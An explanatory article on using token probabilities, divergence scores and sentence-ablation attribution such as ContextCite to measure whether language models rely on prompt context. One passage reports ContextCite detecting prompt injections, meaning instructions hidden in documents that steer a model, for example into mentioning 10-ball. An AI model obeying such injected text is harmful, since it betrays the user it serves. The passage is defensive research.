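# Token probabilities as evidence that a language model used the information it was given

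## What is a token probability, and what would it mean for information to influence an output?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The software picks a next token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The text that a user or company supplies is called the prompt, and it often contains information that the answer should be based on, such as a contract, search results or a doctor's notes.

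It is hard to tell from an answer alone whether the model used the information in its prompt. A correct answer may come entirely from a document in the prompt, or the model might have given the same answer without it because the fact appeared many times in its training text. Researchers try to separate these cases by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer with and without the information in the prompt. This comparison takes little compute and requires no access to the model's internals, but it is easy to conclude more from it than it supports.

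### From prompt to probability

The software cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the network design behind most current models, the vectors pass through a stack of layers. These layers contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so the vector at the final position can depend on everything before it. The model uses this final vector to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number, and it means little on its own because only the gaps between logits affect the token probabilities.

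The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

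The division by the total matters when measuring influence, because a token's probability can fall when only another token's logit has changed. Suppose an addition to the prompt raises the logit of "your" by 1 and leaves the other three unchanged. The probability of "your" rises to 0.32, and that of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.35. "All" is still the most likely token, so under greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token, the next word would be the same as before. Someone who saw only the text would notice no effect, even though the probability of "your" had more than doubled.

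Users can also rescale the logits before softmax by dividing them all by a number called the temperature. Jurafsky and Martin show that, in the same toy case, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 with no change in the prompt. Two probabilities are therefore comparable only if they were computed at the same temperature.

Most research in this area reports the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log probability or logprob. A token that is certain has a log probability of zero, and less likely tokens have more negative values. For example, a probability of 0.44 is a log probability of about −0.8, and 0.08 is about −2.5. The difference between two log probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. It is measured in nats, and a difference of one nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other.

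### Scoring a whole response

Most answers run to more than one token. The chain rule of probability covers this: the probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. One of the textbook's examples is the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The model gives some probability to "Charles", and then, once "Charles" is part of the text, some probability to "Darwin". If those figures were 0.5 and 0.9 (invented here for the arithmetic), the full name would have a probability of 0.45. With logarithms the product becomes a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $n$ tokens:

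$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The log probability of "Charles Darwin" is the sum of the log probabilities of its two tokens, −0.69 plus −0.11, or −0.80. The probability of 0.9 for "Darwin" depends heavily on the "Charles" just before it. Tokens late in a response are often close to certain because of the response's own earlier words, whatever the prompt contained.

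The formula applies to any response, whether or not the model wrote it. A researcher can feed in a fixed text and record the probability of each token that actually comes next, even where the model favoured a different one. This procedure is called teacher forcing. Developers use it in training, where the fixed text is a training document, and it can also score a candidate answer. Researchers can compare two prompts this way because the same words get a score under both, even if the model would have written something else under one of them. The drawback is that the scored text may be something the model would almost never produce by itself.

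Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number no greater than one, so longer texts tend to score lower just because of their length. For example, "Paris" will tend to have a higher summed log probability than "The capital of France is Paris". The usual remedy is to divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives the per-token mean log probability. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses the mean because the candidates it scores are whole sentences.

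Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the negative of this mean log probability. "Charles Darwin" has a mean of −0.40 and so a perplexity of about 1.49. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, the measure applies only to models that predict from left to right, and is not clearly defined for models such as BERT, which fill gaps using the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin add that perplexities from two models are hard to compare if the models split text into tokens differently.

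These worries mostly disappear when one model scores the same response under two prompts, because the tokens are identical and the choice between sum and mean only changes the scale. The mean can still make a large change look small. Suppose that, in a twenty-token sentence, switching prompts raises the log probability of one token, the name that answers the question, by 3 nats and leaves the other nineteen unchanged. The mean rises by only 0.15 nats, although the name has become about twenty times as probable.

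### Influence as a counterfactual

A high token probability does not by itself show that a model used the information in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains a document about France and asks for the capital, and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97. Without the document, the probability might be 0.96, from training alone. Now suppose the prompt contains a notice that a firm will hold its annual meeting in Paris and asks where the meeting is. The model again gives "Paris" 0.97, but without the notice the probability might be 0.02. The probability with the context is the same in both cases, but the log-probability shift, which is the log probability with the context minus the log probability without it, is different. In these hypothetical examples, the shift is 0.01 nats for the capital and 3.9 nats for the meeting.

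A token's raw probability reflects other things besides its general predictability. In *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, Sun and Cai (2026) try to infer from token probabilities whether a text was in a model's training data, so they have to account for variation from the token's rarity, the topic, the writing style, the document's length and the model's calibration (how well its probabilities match real frequencies). One of their measures scores the same token twice, once with the preceding text and once with only a start-of-text marker, and takes the difference in log probability. Sun and Cai say this difference removes part of the token's baseline predictability and isolates what the preceding text adds.

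Information in the prompt influenced the output if the model would have given a different distribution over responses had the information been absent or different. Statisticians define the effect of a medical treatment in the same way, but no patient can both take the drug and go without it. With a language model, a researcher can run both versions of the prompt and compare the outcomes, because the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same from one run to the next.

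Under this definition, information can influence an answer without improving it, so a misleading document can have as much influence as a helpful one. In *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, Cífka and Liutkus (2022) likewise rerun a model on shorter and shorter stretches of the preceding text and measure how its predictions change, regardless of how good the original predictions were.

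Removing information and changing it are separate tests of influence, and they can give different results. Deleting the document about France barely changed the probability of "Paris". Replacing it with a document reporting that the government has moved the capital to Lyon might lower that probability to 0.3. The deletion suggests that the document had little influence, while the replacement would show that the answer depends on the content of that part of the prompt. I would not call either result wrong, because the first test measures the effect of having the document and the second measures the effect of changing its content.

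 A claim of influence is incomplete until it names the alternative.

The influence of a piece of information also depends on the rest of the prompt. If two paragraphs both give the place of the meeting, deleting either one may leave the probability of "Paris" unchanged, though deleting both would sharply reduce it. Cífka and Liutkus give a similar warning about their scores for single tokens. A high score means that the token matters given the text that follows it, but the token may still matter little in isolation. A single pair of runs also covers only one prompt, so researchers have to average over many prompts to support a claim about how a model generally behaves. Liu and Chu therefore state their hypothesis in terms of the expected shift over many pairs of context and query.

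### Presence, processing, influence and use

People who say a model "took the document into account" may mean any of four things. For example, a prompt might contain the sentence "The meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday", followed by a question about which day the meeting is on.

The weakest claim is that the information was in the prompt. Anyone can check this by reading the text that reached the model. The check is worthwhile because some applications truncate long documents before the model runs.

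A stronger claim is that the model processed the information, meaning that its internal vectors came to represent it. The typical evidence is a probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to recover the day of the meeting from those vectors. A successful probe doesn't establish whether the rest of the network uses that information. *Interpretability*, a university lecture by Minneker (2026), distinguishes the representational evidence from probes from the causal evidence that patching provides. In patching, a researcher overwrites an internal vector with one from another run and checks whether the output changes.

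The sentence influenced the output if it changed the output distribution. If "Thursday" has a probability of 0.2 without the sentence and 0.9 with it, the sentence had influence.

The strongest claim is that the model used the information, meaning that the distribution changed because of the sentence's meaning. Swapping the days in "The meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday" keeps the same words but reverses the message, so a model that used the content should now favour "Tuesday". If the probability of "Thursday" rises just as much with either version, it probably rose only because the word appeared in the prompt.

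Context can influence an output even when it is irrelevant to the question. Liu and Chu give a model the context "Paris is part of France" and then ask which country Tokyo is in. The context substantially raises the probability of "France" as the next token, although it has no bearing on Tokyo. This tendency is called contextual entrainment. Their experiments on 26 models found a version of it for whole sentences, in which a sentence that has appeared in the prompt becomes a more likely response. The context clearly had an influence in the Tokyo example, but it would be odd to say that the model used the information to answer the question.

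Comparing an output's probability with and without a piece of information directly tests whether the information influenced the output. Showing that the model processed or used the information takes further steps. A shift in probability implies processing, since a prompt can affect the output only through the model's internal vectors, but a model may also represent information without any change in the measured probability. Showing use requires more than one comparison, because deleting a sentence removes its message and its words and also shortens the prompt, and the shift alone doesn't show which of these changes caused it.

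### Information from training

All of this assumes that the information is in a prompt that can be edited. Information learned in training is spread through the model's weights, so it can't be deleted like a sentence in a prompt. The direct counterpart is to train the model again without the document. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, measured memorisation of a text as how much better, on average, models performed on it when it was in their training set than when it was not. They trained 400 small models for each dataset, which would take too much computation to repeat with a large commercial system.

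*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids retraining by testing whether one model derives from another. Models tend to give slightly higher probability to text that came late in their training, so the test correlates the order of the first model's training passages with the log probabilities that the second model gives them. If the developer shuffled the passages, an independent model can show a correlation only by chance, and the probability of that can be calculated exactly. Subtracting the log probabilities of an unrelated model reduces the noise caused by some passages being easier to predict than others. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but for all but six of the more than 40 derived models, the probability of getting so strong a result by chance was at most about one in a hundred million. The test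 links a model to a training run but doesn't show which document influenced which answer. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026), an essay by one of the co-authors, cautions that memorised text tends to have a high log probability, but so does plenty of text that a model never memorised. This caution also applies to the example of the French capital.

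## How is influence measured by comparing probabilities with and without the information?

Several measures of influence compare a model's probabilities with and without the information, and they can give very different numbers for the same change in the output. Some score a single response, while others score the whole distribution of answers. Only some show which answer became more probable.

One example can illustrate all the measures. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Slovenia, and a researcher then puts the false sentence "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" before the question. The sentence comes from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024). The probabilities below are invented, and each answer counts as a single token.

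| Answer | Probability without the sentence | Probability with the sentence | Log-probability shift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ljubljana | 0.90 | 0.30 | −1.1 |
| Oz | 0.0001 | 0.60 | 8.7 |
| Anything else | 0.0999 | 0.10 | 0.0 |

### The shift for one response

For a context $c$, a query $q$ and a response $y$, the log-probability shift is:

$$\Delta(y) = \log P(y \mid c, q) - \log P(y \mid q) = \log \frac{P(y \mid c, q)}{P(y \mid q)}$$

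"Oz" became 6,000 times as probable, a shift of about 8.7 nats (the natural logarithm of 6,000). The shift for "Ljubljana" in the same pair of runs was −1.1 nats, so a reported shift means little unless the researcher says which response it is for.

In information theory, this quantity is called pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how strongly two specific outcomes are associated. Here the outcomes are one context and one response. Because the query stays in the prompt both times, the full name would be PMI conditional on the query. It is zero when the response is equally probable with and without the context.

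*Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (2023) calls the same formula PMI-Faith and uses it to check whether a chatbot's response is faithful to a document. The query is the conversation so far. If the response is about as probable without the document, the score is close to zero and the response probably doesn't rest on the document. General-purpose models such as GPT-2 and BLOOM compute the two probabilities, and they need not be the model that wrote the response. A high score then means that the document makes the response easier for these models to predict, which is reasonable evidence of faithfulness but only indirect evidence about what influenced the chatbot.

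Because the shift depends on a ratio, its size is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice the change. If the probability of "Oz" had risen from 0.0001 to 0.001, the shift would be 2.3 nats, but the model would still answer "Ljubljana". An answer that starts at 0.90 can gain at most 0.1 nats, however strongly the context supports it.

### Averaging over a dataset

Researchers measure how much a model uses context in general by averaging the shift over many examples. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021) did this in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* for translation systems that receive neighbouring sentences along with the sentence to translate. The neighbouring sentences can determine the right translation. For example, English "it" becomes "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of a noun that may be in the previous sentence.

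Their measure is conditional cross-mutual information, or CXMI. For a source sentence $X$, its human translation $Y$ and the context $C$:

$$\text{CXMI}(C \to Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, C_i)}{P(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the human translations. The right-hand side is the mean log-probability shift of those translations over $N$ examples. CXMI is positive when context makes the human translations more predictable on average, and negative when it makes them less predictable. If the capital question were in a dataset with true answers as the reference, it would contribute −1.1 nats to the average, even though the false sentence had greatly changed the output. CXMI is therefore closer to a measure of helpful influence than of influence in general,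 and misleading contexts can cancel out helpful ones in the average.

Fernandes and colleagues took both probabilities from a single model, which they had trained with varying amounts of context so that it could translate with or without it. If they had compared two separately trained models, a difference might have come from the architecture, the training or the random seed. For translation from English to German, the first sentence of context produced the largest gain. Each further sentence added less, and for context in the original language, the measure sometimes fell as the context grew.

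The measure was tested on examples in which a model must choose between a correct and a wrong translation, and the right choice depends on earlier sentences. An example's shift correlated with whether the model needed the context to choose correctly, at 0.365 and 0.315 on two pronoun test sets and 0.206 on one for consistent word choice. Squaring the largest correlation shows that success on the test accounts for about 13% of the variation in the shift. The link is modest, but a perfect correlation would have been surprising because the measure is meant to cover more than pronouns.

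In a second, more convincing experiment, Fernandes and colleagues trained models while randomly masking words in the sentence to be translated, which should make a model rely more on the neighbouring sentences. CXMI rose as they masked more words.

The same shift for one sentence or one word is called P-CXMI (P for pointwise). *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) computes it for translations of TED talks from English into 14 languages. Many of the words with the highest values were ones that a human translator could not choose from the current sentence alone, such as formal or informal "you", gendered pronouns and verbs in the various Spanish past tenses. The researchers then wrote rules to tag such words automatically and found higher P-CXMI on tagged words than on the rest. This check is somewhat circular, since they had found these categories by looking at words with high P-CXMI,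 but the categories do make linguistic sense.

Liu and Chu restate an earlier finding about probabilities in terms of log probabilities and call the two equivalent for token-level comparisons. The two measures always agree on the direction of a single change, but their averages can differ in sign. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 in one prompt and falls from 0.90 to 0.30 in another, the mean change is +0.6 nats in log probability but −0.30 in probability.

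### Separating two sources of information

A prompt often contains several pieces of information, and a high PMI with the whole prompt doesn't show which of them mattered. Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Human-like informative conversations*, ran into this problem with a chatbot that received the conversation so far and a new fact to bring into it. They wanted the chatbot to respond to what the other person had just said, but the response with the highest PMI often recited the fact and ignored the conversation.

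Their solution was pointwise conditional mutual information. For a response $g$, a conversation history $h$ and a fact $k$:

$$\text{pcmi}_h = \text{pmi}(g; h, k) - \text{pmi}(g; k) = \log \frac{P(g \mid h, k)}{P(g \mid k)}$$

Conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the log-probability of a response changes when the conversation history is added to a prompt that already contains the fact. In one example, PMI with the fact and history together was 150 for a response that mostly copied the fact and 87 for a response that first acknowledged the other speaker. PMI with the history alone was 18 for both, because the fact and the conversation were about the same subject. Conditional PMI was 4 for the mostly copied response and 14 for the one that began with an acknowledgement.

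The capital example shows the effect of conditioning. Suppose the prompt also contains a second sentence saying that Slovenia is governed from Oz. With only this second sentence, "Oz" has a probability of 0.50, and with both sentences it has a probability of 0.66. "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" raises the log probability of "Oz" by 8.7 nats on its own, but by only 0.28 nats when the second sentence is already there. A score near zero may therefore mean only that a source is redundant, as with the two paragraphs that both gave the meeting place.

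Paranjape and Manning asked people to compare pairs of responses that drew about equally on the fact but differed in $\text{pcmi}_h$. In 74% of the 95 pairs where most annotators agreed, they judged the response with the higher $\text{pcmi}_h$ to be better at acknowledging the conversation. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something readers recognise. However, the probabilities came from separately trained models, with the history, the fact or both removed from the training inputs, which reintroduces the differences in training that Fernandes and colleagues had avoided. These differences affect the size of any one score more than the ranking of two responses, because the same models score both.

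### Comparing whole answer distributions

All the measures above require a researcher to pick a response. Du and colleagues instead compare the full distribution of answers with and without the context. Their persuasion score is a KL divergence:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a P(a \mid c, q) \log \frac{P(a \mid c, q)}{P(a \mid q)}$$

The logarithm inside the sum is the shift for answer $a$, so the persuasion score is the average shift, weighted by each answer's probability with the context. In the example it is 0.60 × 8.7 − 0.30 × 1.1, or about 4.9 nats. The score can't be negative, and it is zero only if the context leaves every answer's probability unchanged.

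KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Weighting by the probabilities without the context would give about 1.0 nat, because "Oz" would then have very little weight. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses a symmetric alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It never exceeds 0.69 nats, and in the example it is 0.29.

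The score also depends on what "without the context" means. Du and colleagues formally define the comparison distribution as an average over the answers that all possible contexts would produce. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the score more simply, as a comparison of the answers before and after adding the context, and the figure of 4.9 follows that reading. Under the formal definition, if the pool contains 600 equally likely contexts and the other 599 leave the answers unchanged, the average probability of "Oz" is about 0.0011 and the score drops to about 3.5 nats. With only one other context in the pool, the score would be 0.2 nats, so persuasion scores from different pools of contexts are not directly comparable.

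Du and colleagues tested the score on questions about 122 relations from YAGO, a public database of facts. The relations included capital cities and official languages. For each relation, they took 50 real entities and 50 invented ones and wrote 600 short contexts, some plain, some assertive ("definitely") and some negated. They ran these through six models from Pythia, a family of open research models, ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They could not sum over every possible answer, so they used the distribution of the next token. This makes the score noisy when the answer from the context and the answer from training begin with the same token.

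Contexts that mention the entity in the question should score higher than those that don't. Depending on the model, the difference was significant for 95 to 100% of the relations with open questions and 83 to 100% with yes–no questions. Any sensible measure ought to pass this test, so passing it is reassuring but not strong support.

In a harder test, Du and colleagues checked whether contexts that changed the model's answer scored higher than contexts that did not. For the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, they found a significant difference for 59% of open queries but only 34% of yes–no queries. They suggest that the gap may come from how the model tends to use the words "yes" and "no", or from yes–no questions already containing a candidate answer, but they do not settle the question.

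Part of the explanation may be that the persuasion score measures the size of a change in probabilities but not its direction. If a model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.60, a context that raises this to 0.95 confirms the answer and scores 0.33 nats, while a context that lowers it to 0.45 reverses the answer and scores only 0.05 nats. With just two possible answers, contexts that strengthen the existing answer can easily outscore contexts that overturn it. The true answer to every yes–no question in the study was "yes", and in an appendix the researchers consider that the contexts may simply have raised the model's confidence in that word.

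### How susceptible is a question to context?

The persuasion score describes a context. Averaging it over many contexts for one question gives what Du and colleagues call the susceptibility score:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c P(c)\, \psi(c, q) = H(A \mid q) - H(A \mid C, q)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer $A$, measured in nats. Susceptibility is the mutual information between contexts and answers, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the model's answer once the context is known. The second equality holds only with the formal baseline, the average over contexts. If the pool contained only the Oz sentence and one sentence with no effect, each equally likely, the susceptibility of the capital question would be 0.29 nats. This matches the Jensen–Shannon figure because the two formulas are the same in that case.

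A measure of susceptibility should be lower for things the model knows well. Du and colleagues found significantly lower scores for real entities than for invented ones, using the same 6.9-billion-parameter model, in 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and in 61 with yes–no questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for facts that appeared more often in the training data, but the correlation was only −0.23.

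Estimating the score is slow, since each sampled context needs its own run of the model. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, replace the sampling with a measure of how sensitive the answers are to small changes in the model's input. They treat a context as a small change $\delta$ in the vectors that represent the prompt, for which the KL divergence is approximately

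$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} J\, \delta$$

where the matrix $J$, the Fisher information, describes how quickly the answer distribution changes in each direction. If the changes average to zero and are equally large in all directions, the diagonal entries of $J$ are enough, and their sum is the approximate score. This was 70 times as fast as sampling 256 contexts. Real contexts have no reason to meet that condition, and the researchers concede that it lacks a theoretical motivation and rely on experiments to justify it.

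The experiments partly support the approximation. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, the rank correlation between the fast and the sampled scores was 0.76 on open questions and 0.47 on yes–no questions. The two scores also give different results for familiarity. The fast score is about the same for real and invented entities, but the sampled score in the same experiments is slightly but consistently lower for real ones. This difference is therefore more likely due to the approximation than to an error in the original finding.

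Liu and colleagues also report mean sampled scores for 14 models, ranging from 0.51 to 0.66 nats on open questions and from 0.03 to 0.23 on yes–no questions. A choice between two answers has at most 0.69 nats of uncertainty, and much less if the model is already confident, so there is little for a context to remove. The low yes–no scores therefore don't show that context barely affects those answers. Larger Pythia and GPT-2 models were no less susceptible than smaller ones.

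### Adding a direction

A persuasion score of 4.9 nats doesn't show whether the model moved toward "Oz" or away from it. The targeted persuasion score of Nguyen and colleagues adds this by measuring distance to a target distribution $\sigma$ that the researcher picks:

$$\rho = W\big(P(\cdot \mid q), \sigma\big) - W\big(P(\cdot \mid c, q), \sigma\big)$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one probability distribution over the possible answers into the other, given the work it takes to move a unit of probability between each pair of answers. The score is positive if the context brought the model's answers closer to the target and negative if it moved them further away.

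In the simplest version, BasicTPS, the target puts all probability on one answer, and every other answer is equally far from it. The distance is then one minus the target's probability, and the score reduces to the change in that probability:

$$\text{BasicTPS} = P(a^* \mid c, q) - P(a^* \mid q)$$

It runs from −1 to 1. For "Oz" it is 0.60 − 0.0001, or about 0.60, and for "Ljubljana" it is −0.60.

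So one pair of prompts has produced a shift of 8.7, a KL divergence of 4.9 and a targeted score of 0.60. The KL divergence is below the shift because it averages in the answers that did not gain. The targeted score is on another scale altogether, since it subtracts probabilities where the other two take the logarithm of their ratio. The difference is clearest when the starting probability of "Oz" is a hundred times smaller:

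| Measure | "Oz" starts at 0.0001 | "Oz" starts at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability shift for "Oz" | 8.7 nats | 13.3 nats |
| KL divergence (with the context from without) | 4.9 nats | 7.7 nats |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.29 nats | 0.29 nats |
| BasicTPS toward "Oz" | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A user would see no difference between the two cases, because without the context the model would not answer "Oz" in either. The targeted score is the natural choice for measuring how often the model will now give a particular answer. The shift is better at detecting changes in unlikely answers, and the KL divergence is useful when nobody knows in advance which answer will become more likely. For example, if a context moved the model from "Ljubljana" to "Maribor", BasicTPS toward "Oz" would be zero.

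Other versions of the targeted score account for how similar the answers are. For film ratings from 0 to 9, they weight each unit of probability moved between two ratings by the difference between the ratings divided by nine. If the target is 9 and a review shifts all of the model's probability from 2 to 7, BasicTPS is zero because the probability of 9 hasn't changed, but the distance-based score is 5/9. For words, the weight can be based on the distance between vectors that represent their meanings.

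Nguyen and colleagues first checked BasicTPS on 500 questions about official languages, each preceded by a false statement, using a 7-billion-parameter chat model from the open Qwen 2.5 family. The score was generally higher when the model's top answer changed to match the false statement. It was sometimes also high when the top answer did not match, because the false statement had shifted a lot of probability without making its own answer the most likely. Counting changed answers would have missed this influence. Liu and colleagues make the same point with an answer whose probability falls from 95% to 51% but which is still the most likely.

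In another test, the researchers gave sentences that made one sense of an ambiguous word clear, then asked for the word's meaning. They used 100 words, such as "run", with four senses each. The score toward the intended sense was significantly positive for 92.25% of the 400 senses, and the scores toward the other senses were always significantly negative.

Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen models ten generated reviews of a film, nine positive and one negative, and asked for a rating. They placed the negative review in each of the ten positions in turn, keeping the positive ones in the same order, and flagged positions where the result was an outlier. At all four model sizes, the negative review affected the distance-based score significantly more when it was at the beginning or end of the list than when it was in the middle. The models' actual ratings did not show this pattern, and BasicTPS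 showed it less clearly.

A small average effect can hide large effects on individual labels. Social scientists often give a model detailed definitions of terms such as "left" and "right" before it labels sentences from party manifestos. In one test, with the ordinary expert label as the target, such definitions moved the model toward the experts by an average of only 0.011 for social issues and 0.016 for economic ones. The standard deviations were about 0.31 and 0.24, so the definitions moved many individual labels, some toward the experts and some away. Five labelled examples, given instead of the definitions, moved the model slightly away from the experts on economic issues.

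The targeted score requires a finite list of possible answers, so it works for multiple-choice questions and ratings but not for essays. Nguyen and colleagues also used next-token probabilities in their experiments, so their results share the persuasion score's weakness when two answers begin the same way.

### Varying the length of the context

Researchers can also compare many prompts that contain more and more of the same text, as Cífka and Liutkus do in context length probing. They take every length from 1 to 1,023 tokens and measure how far $P_c$, the prediction from the last $c$ tokens, lies from the prediction with the maximum context:

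$$D_c = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[P_{c_{\max}} \,\|\, P_c\big]$$

When the full prompt is the Oz sentence followed by the question, $D_c$ for the question alone is 4.9 nats. This is the same comparison as the persuasion score with an empty baseline. $D_c$ reaches zero when the prompt includes the whole sentence. Its values at the lengths in between show where the prediction changes, and the drop from one length to the next gives a score for the token just added.

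Cífka and Liutkus applied the method to two GPT-2 models and to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on eight English documents. Most of the improvement in prediction came from contexts of 8 to 256 tokens. Names were an exception. They were the hardest words to predict from short contexts, but they kept getting easier as the context grew and became easier than ordinary nouns at 162 tokens. The models are old and the sample is small, so the exact lengths probably don't carry over to current systems. The method also involves running the model roughly once per token of the document.

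*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) measures this with the minimal context length, the smallest number of preceding tokens from which the model's top prediction is the actual next token and has a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. For example, if the document continues with "Ljubljana", the question about Slovenia's capital is enough context by itself. The minimal context length measures how much text a correct prediction needs, so it can't show when context misleads the model.

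Longer contexts contain more words as well as more information, so a curve of predictions against context length mixes the effects of both. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) controls for this by scoring the same target text after the real preceding tokens and after the same tokens in random order. It does this with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, at context lengths from 0 to 1,024 tokens. Subtracting the improvement with shuffled context from the improvement with real context leaves the part that depends on word order.

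## Which part of the information made the difference?

Comparing a prompt with and without a document gives one number for the whole document, even if it has 98 sentences and the answer depends on two. Context attribution scores each part of the document, usually each sentence, by how much it contributed to a response the model has already written. Most methods get these scores by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and measuring how the probability of that response changes.

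### Removing one sentence at a time

In leave-one-out attribution, a researcher deletes sentence $s_i$ from the context $C$, keeps everything else, and scores the original response $R$ again:

$$\text{LOO}_i = \log P(R \mid C, q) - \log P(R \mid C \setminus s_i, q)$$

This is the log-probability shift from the previous section, except that both runs now include the rest of the context. The score is negative if the response is more probable without the sentence.

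All of this explains one response, so it helps if that response is typical of the model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the most frequent of 500 responses to the same prompt when a model samples its answers at random.

Leave-one-out takes one run of the model for each sentence, plus one for the full prompt. That can mean many runs, since the Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a common question-answering dataset, average 166 sentences and the longest has 872. Leave-one-out can also miss repeated facts, such as the meeting place that appeared in two paragraphs.

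### Fitting a model to random deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems by deleting many sentences at once. The method draws random subsets of the sentences, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. For each subset, it runs the model on the shortened context and records the probability of the original response. It then fits a simple formula that predicts this probability from which sentences were kept.

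A formula that adds up contributions could easily predict a probability above one or below zero. ContextCite therefore converts each probability $p$ to log odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which can be any number. Log odds are also known as the logit of a probability, although they are not the raw token scores that go into softmax. A probability of 0.9 has log odds of 2.2, a probability of 0.5 has log odds of zero, and 0.1 has −2.2. The formula is then linear:

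$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is in the subset and 0 otherwise. ContextCite scores each sentence by its weight $w_i$, which estimates how much the sentence adds to the log odds of the response.

In one example, 32 random subsets were enough to estimate the weights of all 98 sentences in an article about Antarctica. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses the lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero by penalising their total size. This works if only a few sentences matter, because the number of subsets required then grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences. Here, two sentences had most of the influence, and removing both changed the log odds by about the sum of their separate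 effects.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether only a few sentences matter by deleting sentences one at a time and counting how many deletions changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The count was usually small, but it was probably too low, because a fact that appears twice would look irrelevant when deleting one copy leaves the other in place.

### How well do the scores predict?

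Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate attribution methods in two ways. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is how much the log probability of the response falls when they delete the $k$ highest-scoring sentences together. A larger drop means the method found sentences with more influence on the response. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole list of scores. To compute it, they draw new random subsets of the sentences, predict the effect of each subset by adding up the scores of the sentences kept, and take the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order.

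They tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news summaries, with Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 subsets, ContextCite generally matched or beat leave-one-out, the model's attention weights, gradients and a measure of text similarity. Average attention weights came close for Llama but did badly for Phi. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports an LDS between 0.77 and 0.97 for ContextCite on the same datasets, with three Llama and Qwen models. Scores for single words are less reliable, possibly because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

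Attribution can also help detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document the model reads. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time for both handwritten attacks and attacks found by automated search. Their detailed results support this only when the cases are pooled. ContextCite ranked the injection first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama, but in only 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi and 85% of about 20 automated ones.

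ContextCite tended to miss injected instructions with a subtle effect, such as one telling the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player. Another apparent miss may have been correct. When Phi refused to summarise an article about a town, ContextCite gave the top score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, rather than to the injected instruction. Phi refused to discuss the article even without that instruction.

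### Sentences that repeat or complete each other

Suppose two sentences both say that the meeting is in Paris. The response "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of them is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero.

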